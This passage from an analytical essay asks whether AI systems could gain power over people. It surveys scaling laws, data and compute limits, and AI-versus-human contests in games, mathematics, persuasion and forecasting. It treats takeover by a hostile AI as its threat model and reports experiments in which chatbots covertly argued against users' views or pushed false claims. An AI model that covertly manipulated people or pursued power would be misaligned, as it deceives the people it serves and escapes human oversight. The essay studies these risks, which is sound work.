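But the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens reveal little about ability. If the whole improvement of 0.12 fell on one token in twenty, such as the answer to a sum or the name of the culprit in a detective story, the probability of getting those tokens right would rise about twelvefold. Small gains also compound in long tasks. An agent that makes a mistake on 2 percent of steps finishes a 100-step task without a mistake 13 percent of the time. Halving its error rate raises that to 37 percent.

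For example, the estimated loss using the 2022 constants is 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, a difference of less than 3 percent. Yet Chinchilla correctly answered 67.5 percent of the questions on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, over 7 percentage points more than Gopher.

A lower loss does not guarantee better performance on a particular task. The model might improve mainly at spelling, style and obscure facts, and a task can contain a step that the model still cannot do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, discusses emergent abilities, which appear rather suddenly as models grow, and inverse scaling, where larger models do worse. A developer can therefore forecast the next model's loss much better than its abilities.

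Predicting human text as well as the floor in the formula allows could also require abilities that no human has. For example, someone who could predict the results of an experiment from a description of its method would know more than the scientist did before running it. But the scaling laws do not show that training on text produces such abilities.

### How far the error curve extends

*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla measurements later researchers could recover stop at 16 billion parameters and 318 billion tokens. The worked example ends at more than 40 times both figures. The Chinchilla model successfully tested the rule for dividing compute, but at only about four times both figures.

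Developers have since used more compute than the worked example covers. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, more than eight times the example's largest amount, though perhaps half of it went on reinforcement learning. Such models kept getting better, which is evidence that returns did not suddenly stop. This doesn't confirm the formula, because the newer models also have better algorithms and data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns that slopes differ between experimental conditions and treats a scaling law as a local empirical model. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide to the effect of roughly ten times more compute on models built in a similar way, but a much weaker guide to the effect of 10,000 times more.

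### Learning by trial and thinking for longer

Text prediction is now only part of training; the other main part is reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time to find out how its benefits grow with compute. Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, which practised on mathematics problems and then attempted 1,000 that it had not seen. The share it solved followed an S-shaped curve:

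*R* = *R*<sub>0</sub> + (*R*<sub>max</sub> − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub>/*C*)<sup>k</sup>)

Here *R* is the share of problems solved after training with compute *C*, *R*<sub>0</sub> is the share at the start and *R*<sub>max</sub> is the ceiling. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of their longest run and closely predicted the next 50,000.

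Their best method had a ceiling of 61 percent on these problems, well below the 100 percent limit that makes some levelling off unavoidable. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer had raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent, and larger models had higher ceilings. A plateau in one experiment may therefore reflect only the method and model size used.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that most training runs end long before the plateau, and that a simple rule in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points fits them just as well. In mathematics, predictions from these curves were highly reliable up to twice the compute. They were less reliable in coding and planning, and planning is closer to what people do to win power.

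Developers can also let the finished model reason for longer. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared this with doing more reinforcement learning, using charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Letting o1 reason 100 times as much raised its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chart for the later model o3 fits this.

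Each new generation of GPT used about 100 times more compute in the first stage of training than the one before. Ord then calculated that matching the gain from one such jump takes roughly 1,000 times more reasoning or a million times more reinforcement learning. Developers could afford the early increases in reinforcement learning because it had added only about 1 percent to the cost of training. Once it accounts for half of the cost, as xAI suggested it did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times more expensive. Ord concluded that this cheap growth was nearly over and that the main route left was longer reasoning, whose cost recurs with every use.

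Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer reasoning is often the more efficient choice for problems a model can already solve, but makes two objections. First, Ord's factor of 10,000 comes from a few points on charts whose compute axes have no numbers, and better methods can change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best method improved more than twice as steeply as a common older one. Second, the cost of long reasoning falls quickly. In April 2025, an OpenAI model needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, a newer one needed 5 million tokens to do the same, at about a third of the price.

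More recent evidence favours Epoch AI on cost. If the gains came mainly from paying for more reasoning, they should shrink when researchers cap spending on a model relative to the cost of a human worker. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the length of task that models can complete still doubled about every three months under strict caps, although the models may have succeeded mostly on the cheaper tasks of each length. Ord's point about the starting base still holds. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* similarly concluded in 2025 that compute for reinforcement learning could grow tenfold every few months only until it caught up with total training compute, after which it would grow about fourfold a year.

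### The falling price of a given score

The 13-fold yearly fall in price is an average over five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on these benchmarks fell by about 47 percent each quarter. For example, the price of scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

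The rate of decline depends on what researchers measure. Roodman and Bye found declines of 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold. The decline also slows over time, from about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a level of performance to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge a premium at first, until competition removes it.

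Better chips explain only a small part of this fall in price. AI chip performance per dollar has risen by about 49 percent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI figures that Heffernan reports in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*. Most of the rest must come from better algorithms, smaller models that imitate larger ones, and changes in profit margins. These smaller models tend to do better on benchmarks than on less predictable work, so the price of useful labour has probably fallen by less than 13-fold.

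For the compute premise, falling prices mean that the number of AI copies can grow much faster than the number of chips. They are not evidence that AI will become more capable, because each price curve starts only after some model has reached the score it tracks.

### How much human text is left

Under the scaling formula, training data must grow along with the model, but the supply of human-written text is limited. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repeated use. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about a twentieth of that stock.

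The date can be checked against the scaling laws. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion parameters and take 2.7 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP to train. That is 54 times the compute of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers would reach that amount around the beginning of 2028. They could run out of data sooner, because they often train smaller models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run.

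With the 2022 constants, this model would have about a fifth of Chinchilla's reducible error. If the formula holds that far, then by the time human text ran out, models would have learned most of what they can from it about predicting human text. The shortage matters more for learning things that the text doesn't contain.

Some people think the shortage has already arrived. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, said that AI training had "exhausted basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge", according to TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*. The disagreement is partly about the quality of the text. An earlier Epoch AI estimate counted only 9 trillion words of high-quality text, or about 12 trillion tokens, and developers have already had to use more than that. They can reuse text, but *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes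 how each repetition adds less than the one before.

### Data that AI makes for itself

Developers can also have models write new training data. Andrew Duncan of the Alan Turing Institute warned in the same TRT World article that heavy reliance on such synthetic data brings diminishing returns and can lead to "model collapse", in which a model's output gets worse. A model that trains on its own unchecked essays learns nothing new about the world and may reinforce its mistakes.

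Compute can replace human data in fields where answers can be checked easily and reliably. For example, if a model makes a thousand attempts at a proof and a program can tell which one is correct, the successful attempt is new and reliable training data. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes a trend in this direction, from synthetic instructions to reasoning scored by automatic checkers, and eventually to experiments that AI chooses itself. Ord notes that learning this way is inefficient, because reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as text prediction does. But it can take a model beyond what people know, which imitation alone may not do.

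The method is much slower when results must be checked in the physical world. According to the same paper, data in science, robotics and medicine often arrive one experiment or measurement at a time, and no amount of compute can speed up a chemical reaction. More robots and laboratories would allow more experiments at once, but they cost money and take time to build.

### Sample efficiency and the activities with little data

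People learn language from far less text than models do. A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard 73 million by the age of ten. Llama 3's training data contained about 11 trillion words, or 150,000 times as many. If the child heard three times as much, the ratio would still be 50,000.

The comparison is unfair to the model in some ways. The model has learned dozens of languages, several programming languages and much more science than a ten-year-old. The child also learns from more than words, with a brain already shaped by evolution. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models need fewer examples to reach the same performance, but current models still depend more on the quantity of data than people do.

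That matters little in fields like programming, where examples are plentiful, but a great deal in activities for which little data exists. Records of secret decisions, such as war plans and the private side of negotiations, are mostly absent from public text. Other events, such as nuclear crises, have happened only a handful of times. Some decisions also take decades to show results. A government that waits 20 years to see how an alliance turns out can learn from five such trials in a century, and faster chips do not shorten the wait. Many of the decisions by which states gain and lose power are secret, rare and slow to show results.

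Understanding AI's 2023 essay *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* bases its case against AI takeover on the claim that knowledge limits most important work more than computing power does. A physics student who reached the frontier after 20 textbooks would not become superhuman by reading 200, because the other 180 would contain little new. Much valuable knowledge is in the heads and private files of millions of people and organisations, and armies are unlikely to share theirs with a rogue AI. The essay therefore predicts many specialised AI systems rather than a single dominant one.

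There are two good replies. Nick Bostrom told the essay's author that a more intelligent designer could avoid some trial and error by choosing designs that work whatever the unknown details turn out to be. The second reply is that organisations can give AI their private data, and an army that uses AI to plan operations has a strong reason to do so. This weakens the claim that AI will lack the knowledge but supports the claim that the knowledge will stay divided among rivals.

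Human leaders also have few examples to learn from. An AI that could learn as much as they do from each case and think faster would not need much data to outperform them at strategy. So the data premise offers little support in these activities, and the argument depends on better sample efficiency or on general reasoning that carries over from other fields.

### Whether the growth can continue

The case for continued returns rests on more than one curve, because developers can use compute to train larger models, give them more practice or let them reason for longer, and when one of these became expensive they moved to another. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling the key to AI progress. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which considers how AI might go far beyond human level, acknowledges that parts of the current approach seem to be nearing their limits. It still expects that a few more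 orders of magnitude of "effective compute", which also counts better algorithms, are possible in principle over the next years. As for data, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an argument that most algorithmic progress gets more out of each piece of data, in which case data may never be the limit. AI systems that help with AI research could speed up such progress.

Investment in computation has also continued. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

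However, this kind of growth can't continue for long. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year. At that pace, an annual rate of $40 billion would become $640 billion in two years and about $2.6 trillion in three, or roughly 8 percent of US GDP. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI, whose panel of 12 experts reported in November 2026, found that scaling was running short of new high-quality data and that compute for leading models cost too much. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel wrote that AI "is not yet paying its way" and expected the next phase to rely on better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

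Some of the past growth also came from conditions that will not recur. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that when the boom began, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for games, and could switch to AI chips. Vast amounts of text were already digital. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but it grew only 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

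Training compute cannot grow fivefold a year for long if the supply of chips grows 2.6-fold, because each year's leading training run would take up nearly twice as large a share of the world's chips as the last. Part of the difference has come from training runs getting longer, by about 1.5-fold a year according to Heffernan, but a developer cannot keep extending runs without delaying the finished model. The hundredfold increase in the worked example takes just under three years at fivefold growth and nearly five years at 2.6-fold growth.

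Electricity sets a later limit. The energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers has improved about 1.34-fold a year, according to Heffernan, so 2.6-fold growth in compute nearly doubles the demand for power each year. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the power demand of the world's AI chips at more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026, and Stanford's AI Index puts that of the data centres around them at about 30. If demand kept growing at that rate from either figure, AI would need as much electricity as the world now generates within seven to nine years. Growth has to slow well before then unless efficiency improves much faster or the world builds power stations at an unprecedented rate.

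Money will probably limit the growth of compute before electricity does. The next hundredfold increase in compute will cost far more than the last one, and investors will pay for it only if they expect the models to earn the money back. Continued growth therefore depends on how much valuable work AI can do, which a falling loss does not measure.

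## Contests between AI systems and people

Researchers can test directly whether AI does something better than people by giving both the same task and comparing the results. Such contests are the main evidence on the transfer premise. The early ones were board games, which have little to do with power, but more recent ones cover political persuasion and forecasting world events, which are much more relevant.

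### Chess and Go

In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet AI researchers that no computer would beat him within ten years, and in 1978 he won the bet. In 1996 Levy predicted that Garry Kasparov, the world champion, would beat IBM's computer Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won that match 4–2 but lost the rematch a year later, as the essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* recounts.

Deep Blue won mainly by search. It examined about 200 million positions a second, following moves and replies many steps ahead, and scored the positions with rules its programmers had written. This method didn't work for Go because a player has around 250 possible moves each turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody could write good rules for scoring a position.

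DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned to judge positions from human games and then from games against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, while a person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

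DeepMind also measured how much search still contributed. A version of AlphaGo Zero that trained for 40 days had a rating of 5,185 when it searched before each move. When it played the move its network ranked best, without searching, its rating was 3,055. By the standard formula, it would win about one game in 200,000 against the version that searched. Both the practice games and the search took a great deal of compute.

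Board games are unusually well suited to learning through repeated practice. Because the rules are exact, a program can work out where a move leads without making it, and after a loss it can simply reset the board and play again. A general can't refight a lost war a million times with small changes. Chess and Go therefore show how far AI can surpass people when practice is unlimited, but they provide little evidence about activities where practice is scarce.

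### Mathematics and cryptography

Mathematics also has exact rules, and in 2026 AI systems began to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. On 6 October OpenAI announced that its agents had solved at least 372 of about 4,000 long-standing problems. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that each solution took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning on average with the company's public models. The 372 included 90 of the top 500 open problems on one ranking cited in Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

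On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

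In December the LessWrong writer djbinder reported in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples, which can sometimes be found just by trying enough cases, made up only about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

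Cryptography bears more directly on power, since states and banks depend on it. In July Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, measured in bits. Each lost bit halves an attacker's work, so this made HAWK far easier to break. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

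All these successes depended on answers that somebody could check. OpenAI's agents solved about 9 percent of the problems they attempted. That is impressive in mathematics, where people can keep the correct proofs and throw away the rest, but a military adviser who was right 9 percent of the time, and couldn't tell which 9 percent, would be useless. Even in mathematics, checking was incomplete. Only 127 of the 372 solutions came with Lean proofs, which a computer can verify. By Mowshowitz's account, OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, all from the group without Lean proofs. The mathematics blog post *Slopocalypse* also says that some of the October proofs were wrong.

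A checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that it answers the question people meant to ask. Left to Solve, a website where volunteers set their own AI agents to work on open problems, reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in November. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* notes that some were valid proofs, but of questions that had been mistranslated into Lean. Stating the goal correctly is often harder in politics or war, and no program can confirm that a plan achieves it.

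A verified discovery may also have little practical effect. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that AI was credited with most of the additional security flaws disclosed in 2026 for cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used pieces of software. But lists of flaws that attackers have exploited grew much more slowly than lists of known flaws.

### Persuading people in conversation

Persuasion is more directly connected to power, because politicians, campaigners and lobbyists all depend on it. A computer can't check whether an argument is persuasive the way it can check a proof, but researchers can measure how much the argument changes people's opinions.

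*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison with skilled people, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with either an AI or a person, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

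The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points relative to the control group, more than any group of people did.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
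| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the ten proposals themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they spent another eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each person's results separately, nobody's exceeded the AI average. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person, depending on which group that person belonged to.

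The AI's advantage came largely from the amount it wrote. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did only as well as the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of people and AI systems, the number of claims strongly predicted persuasion, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

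This is the clearest case so far of a computational advantage carrying over to an activity that brings power. It also suggests that human reading speed limits the advantage. A person who reads 250 words a minute already needs over a minute to read each of the AI's replies, so an AI that wrote ten times as much would gain little.

The fourth experiment tested whether people would also donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised an extra 21 pence per person and the canvassers an extra 7. That is a large difference in skill, but the sums were so small that giving required little persuasion.

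Most of the effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after four and a half months. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after one month. An AI would probably have to keep talking to people to sustain a change in their opinions for years.

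Seven leading AI models also outperformed standard campaign advertisements at persuading people in experiments with 19,145 participants, reported in Chen, Kalla and Le's *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers as the contest with debaters, found sizable effects on political behaviour. But the approaches that changed opinions most weren't reliably the ones that led people to act, and giving people a lot of information was less effective at getting them to act.

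### Personal data about the listener

If Harari's formula is right, an AI with no data about its listener should have no power over them, and one with a detailed profile should have much more.

The contest with debaters is evidence against the first half of this claim. The AI was instructed to provide information about the policy, and it could move strangers' opinions by 13 points without having profiles of them.

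Experiments that give AI systems personal data about the listener have mostly found small gains in persuasiveness. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which covered nearly 77,000 people, found that tailoring arguments to the listener's characteristics and views added less than one percentage point on average. A tenfold increase in the compute used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Training a model to persuade and instructing it to use many facts had larger effects than personal data.

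One well-known experiment, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), points the other way. It had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given its opponent's age, sex, education, politics and a few other details, the odds that the opponent would move towards its side were 81 percent higher than with a human debater. Without those details, its lead was too small to distinguish from chance. But this experiment was less than a fiftieth of the size of the other one and split its participants among many conditions, so the larger experiment is the better guide to the average effect.

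Neither experiment tested the kind of data that Harari feared, such as years of private messages or continuous measurements of the body. Such data may be far more useful than a short questionnaire. So far, though, AI's persuasive advantage comes much more from information about the subject than from information about the listener.

### Persuasion outside experiments

In these experiments, researchers paid people to read what the AI wrote. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single openly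 persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument.

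This is strong evidence against the idea that a widely used chatbot could quietly change people's politics through occasional remarks. It is weaker evidence about people who ask a chatbot how to vote, because they have chosen the longer conversation. A one-point shift could also decide a close election if the same chatbot argued for one side with most voters, though the more people it did this with, the more likely someone would be to notice.

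In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli looks for effects in real politics. He reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Republicans did about 90 percent of the spending, yet polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence, since many things affect elections and an advertisement isn't a conversation. A better example is a campaign that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7 percent of the voters replied, so even if each of those who did had moved by 13 points, average opinion among the targeted voters would have moved by only about 0.2 points.

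People can also defend themselves. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which a short warning before the conversation made people harder to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain, in which a chatbot was less persuasive when a notice disclosed that it was trying to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling a message as AI-generated has not made it less persuasive. Knowing a chatbot's purpose seems to matter more to people than knowing it is a machine, but a hostile AI would have good reason to hide its purpose.

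### Forecasting world events

Anyone who wants to gain or keep power has to anticipate wars, elections and markets. The best human forecasters, called superforecasters, can predict whether an event will happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters can 60 days ahead.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, its continuing test of forecasting ability. This was slightly earlier than expected. A 2025 projection cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) put parity around late 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

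An AI system has also won a public forecasting tournament. The forecasting platform Metaculus holds a cup each season, with about 50 questions on subjects such as elections and military attacks. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15 percent chance that an AI would win the summer cup. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won it on 5 September and that other AIs came second and fifth.

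Luck can greatly affect results over fifty questions, so ForecastBench is better evidence than the cup. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, calls the tournaments "exhibition results". In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models would not pass its professional forecasters until mid-2027. But that projection was for standard models, and the leading systems add software that guides a model through a long research process.

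The AI systems' main advantage is again the amount they can read. According to Telling the Future, an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take a person a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board. Its developers can also give an AI only the information available before a past event, ask for a forecast, change its instructions and ask again, much like resetting a chessboard. A human forecaster can't start over in this way because they can't forget who won the last election. This repetition partly makes up for the scarcity of examples in politics, although it can't add new elections or wars to the record.

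The forecasts are also cheap. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for a forecast that took five minutes and cited 212 sources, while a team of superforecasters can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. The developer did not expect to repeat this, because the AI had already made the easy profits and now faced competitors with similar systems.

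Conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if somebody takes a particular action, matter more for gaining power than ordinary forecasts do. For example, a strategist cares more about whether a threat would make an enemy back down than about whether the enemy will back down anyway. In a Forecasting Research Institute test, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The test took place about a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an Astral Codex Ten essay of November 2026. The experts interviewed for the essay thought that AI was improving but still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. Conditional forecasts are also harder to score, because nobody sees what would have happened under the other choice.

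### Narayanan and Kapoor's two predictions

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)" or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". The prediction applied particularly to "teams of humans", "especially if augmented with simple automated tools".

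Their reason was that these tasks have a high "irreducible error", and that people are already close to it. A common way of scoring forecasts shows what this means. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability of *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the average score is

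(*p* − *q*)<sup>2</sup> + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster can reduce only the first term. If an event has a 70 percent chance, someone who says 60 percent will score 0.22 on average, and a perfect forecaster, who says 70 percent, will score 0.21. If most political events are about this uncertain and good forecasters are already within ten points of the truth, even a far more intelligent AI could improve on them very little.

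However, the floor depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose an obscure document shows that half of these 70 percent events really have a 90 percent chance and the other half a 50 percent chance. A forecaster who has read it can score 0.17, so an AI that reads thousands of such documents can do better than the apparent limit. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a related objection, that an apparent limit on prediction can be a limit of people. Its example is protein structures, which people could predict with only about 40 percent accuracy until DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90 percent.

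Taken literally, the forecasting prediction has not failed yet. AI systems have matched top forecasters and sometimes beaten them, but no published test shows them clearly ahead of teams with good tools. Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning also implies parity, since an AI that approached the same limit as people would end up level with them. If AI keeps improving at its recent pace, it should be well ahead by mid-2027, and Astral Codex Ten treats whether that happens as the test of whether there is a ceiling near the human level.

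The persuasion prediction is harder to judge because it concerns actions against people's own interests. Changing an opinion about a policy requires no sacrifice, and giving a few pence to a children's charity requires very little. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the prediction. In its experiments, with 3,996 Americans, AI models could increase belief in conspiracy theories substantially as well as reduce it. But the experiments measured beliefs rather than actions, and later corrections reversed the effect. A real test would resemble fraud, and an ethics committee is unlikely to approve an experiment in which participants could lose their savings.

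The persuasion prediction has not been tested in its original form, but the reasoning behind it is now weaker. AI beat coached champions by 4 points in text conversations, which could not have happened if trained people were close to the limit of what argument can do.

### People who use AI

In most of these contests, an AI competed against people who had no AI to help them. In a real struggle for power, people would use AI too. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that an AI with its own long-term plans should be compared with a person using AI tools, partly because they expect AI's advantage to shrink as plans get longer.

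Chess provides the longest record of teams that combine people and computers. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which each player can consult a computer. In 1998 he drew 3–3 in this format with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers had removed most of Kasparov's advantage. In an open tournament in 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had computers, because the amateurs were better at deciding which program to trust and which positions to explore.

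According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the human partner stopped providing this advantage around 2013, although Kasparov went on defending such teams until at least 2017. Once the program is far better than the player, most of the player's changes to its moves make them worse.

The same pattern appears in other tasks. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations generally did better than either partner when people were stronger, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent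 and the combination 69 percent. Combinations also did better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since become the stronger partner in many more tasks.

People can still contribute a great deal to frontier research. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until Claude took the lead near the end, and a researcher worked with the model that broke HAWK. People with computers can also find weaknesses in systems that seem unbeatable. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for mistakes by KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games, using a strategy simple enough for a skilled amateur to learn and beat KataGo without a computer's help. An AI whose average performance is superhuman can therefore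 still have exploitable weaknesses, though people need time and access to find them.

People can also let their own AI act for them. In the persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could send AI-written replies. A campaigner who could paste them would have been as persuasive as the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that AI is in no useful sense more intelligent than people who act with its help. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this is true almost by definition, since any improvement in the AI then counts as an improvement in the person.

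If two rivals have equally good AI, neither gains an advantage from it, even if it is far better than unaided people. But someone who can no longer improve on the AI's advice must follow it to stay competitive, often without being able to judge whether it is sound. So a person can match a hostile AI only with the help of an AI that is about as capable and reliably serves its user, and none of these contests tested that reliability.

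## Tests of long tasks and long-range planning

Winning power usually takes years, and the people attempting it often can't tell whether their plan is working. By contrast, a debate lasts 14 minutes, and a computer can check a proof. AI's lead might shrink on tasks that take years. If it does, the transfer premise would hold for many of the skills needed to win power but fail for the planning that combines them.

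### Barak and Edelman's argument

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman made this objection at length in late 2022. They expected AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science, and they were willing to assume that somebody would build an AI with long-term plans of its own. But they doubted that such an AI would have a decisive advantage over people who use AI.

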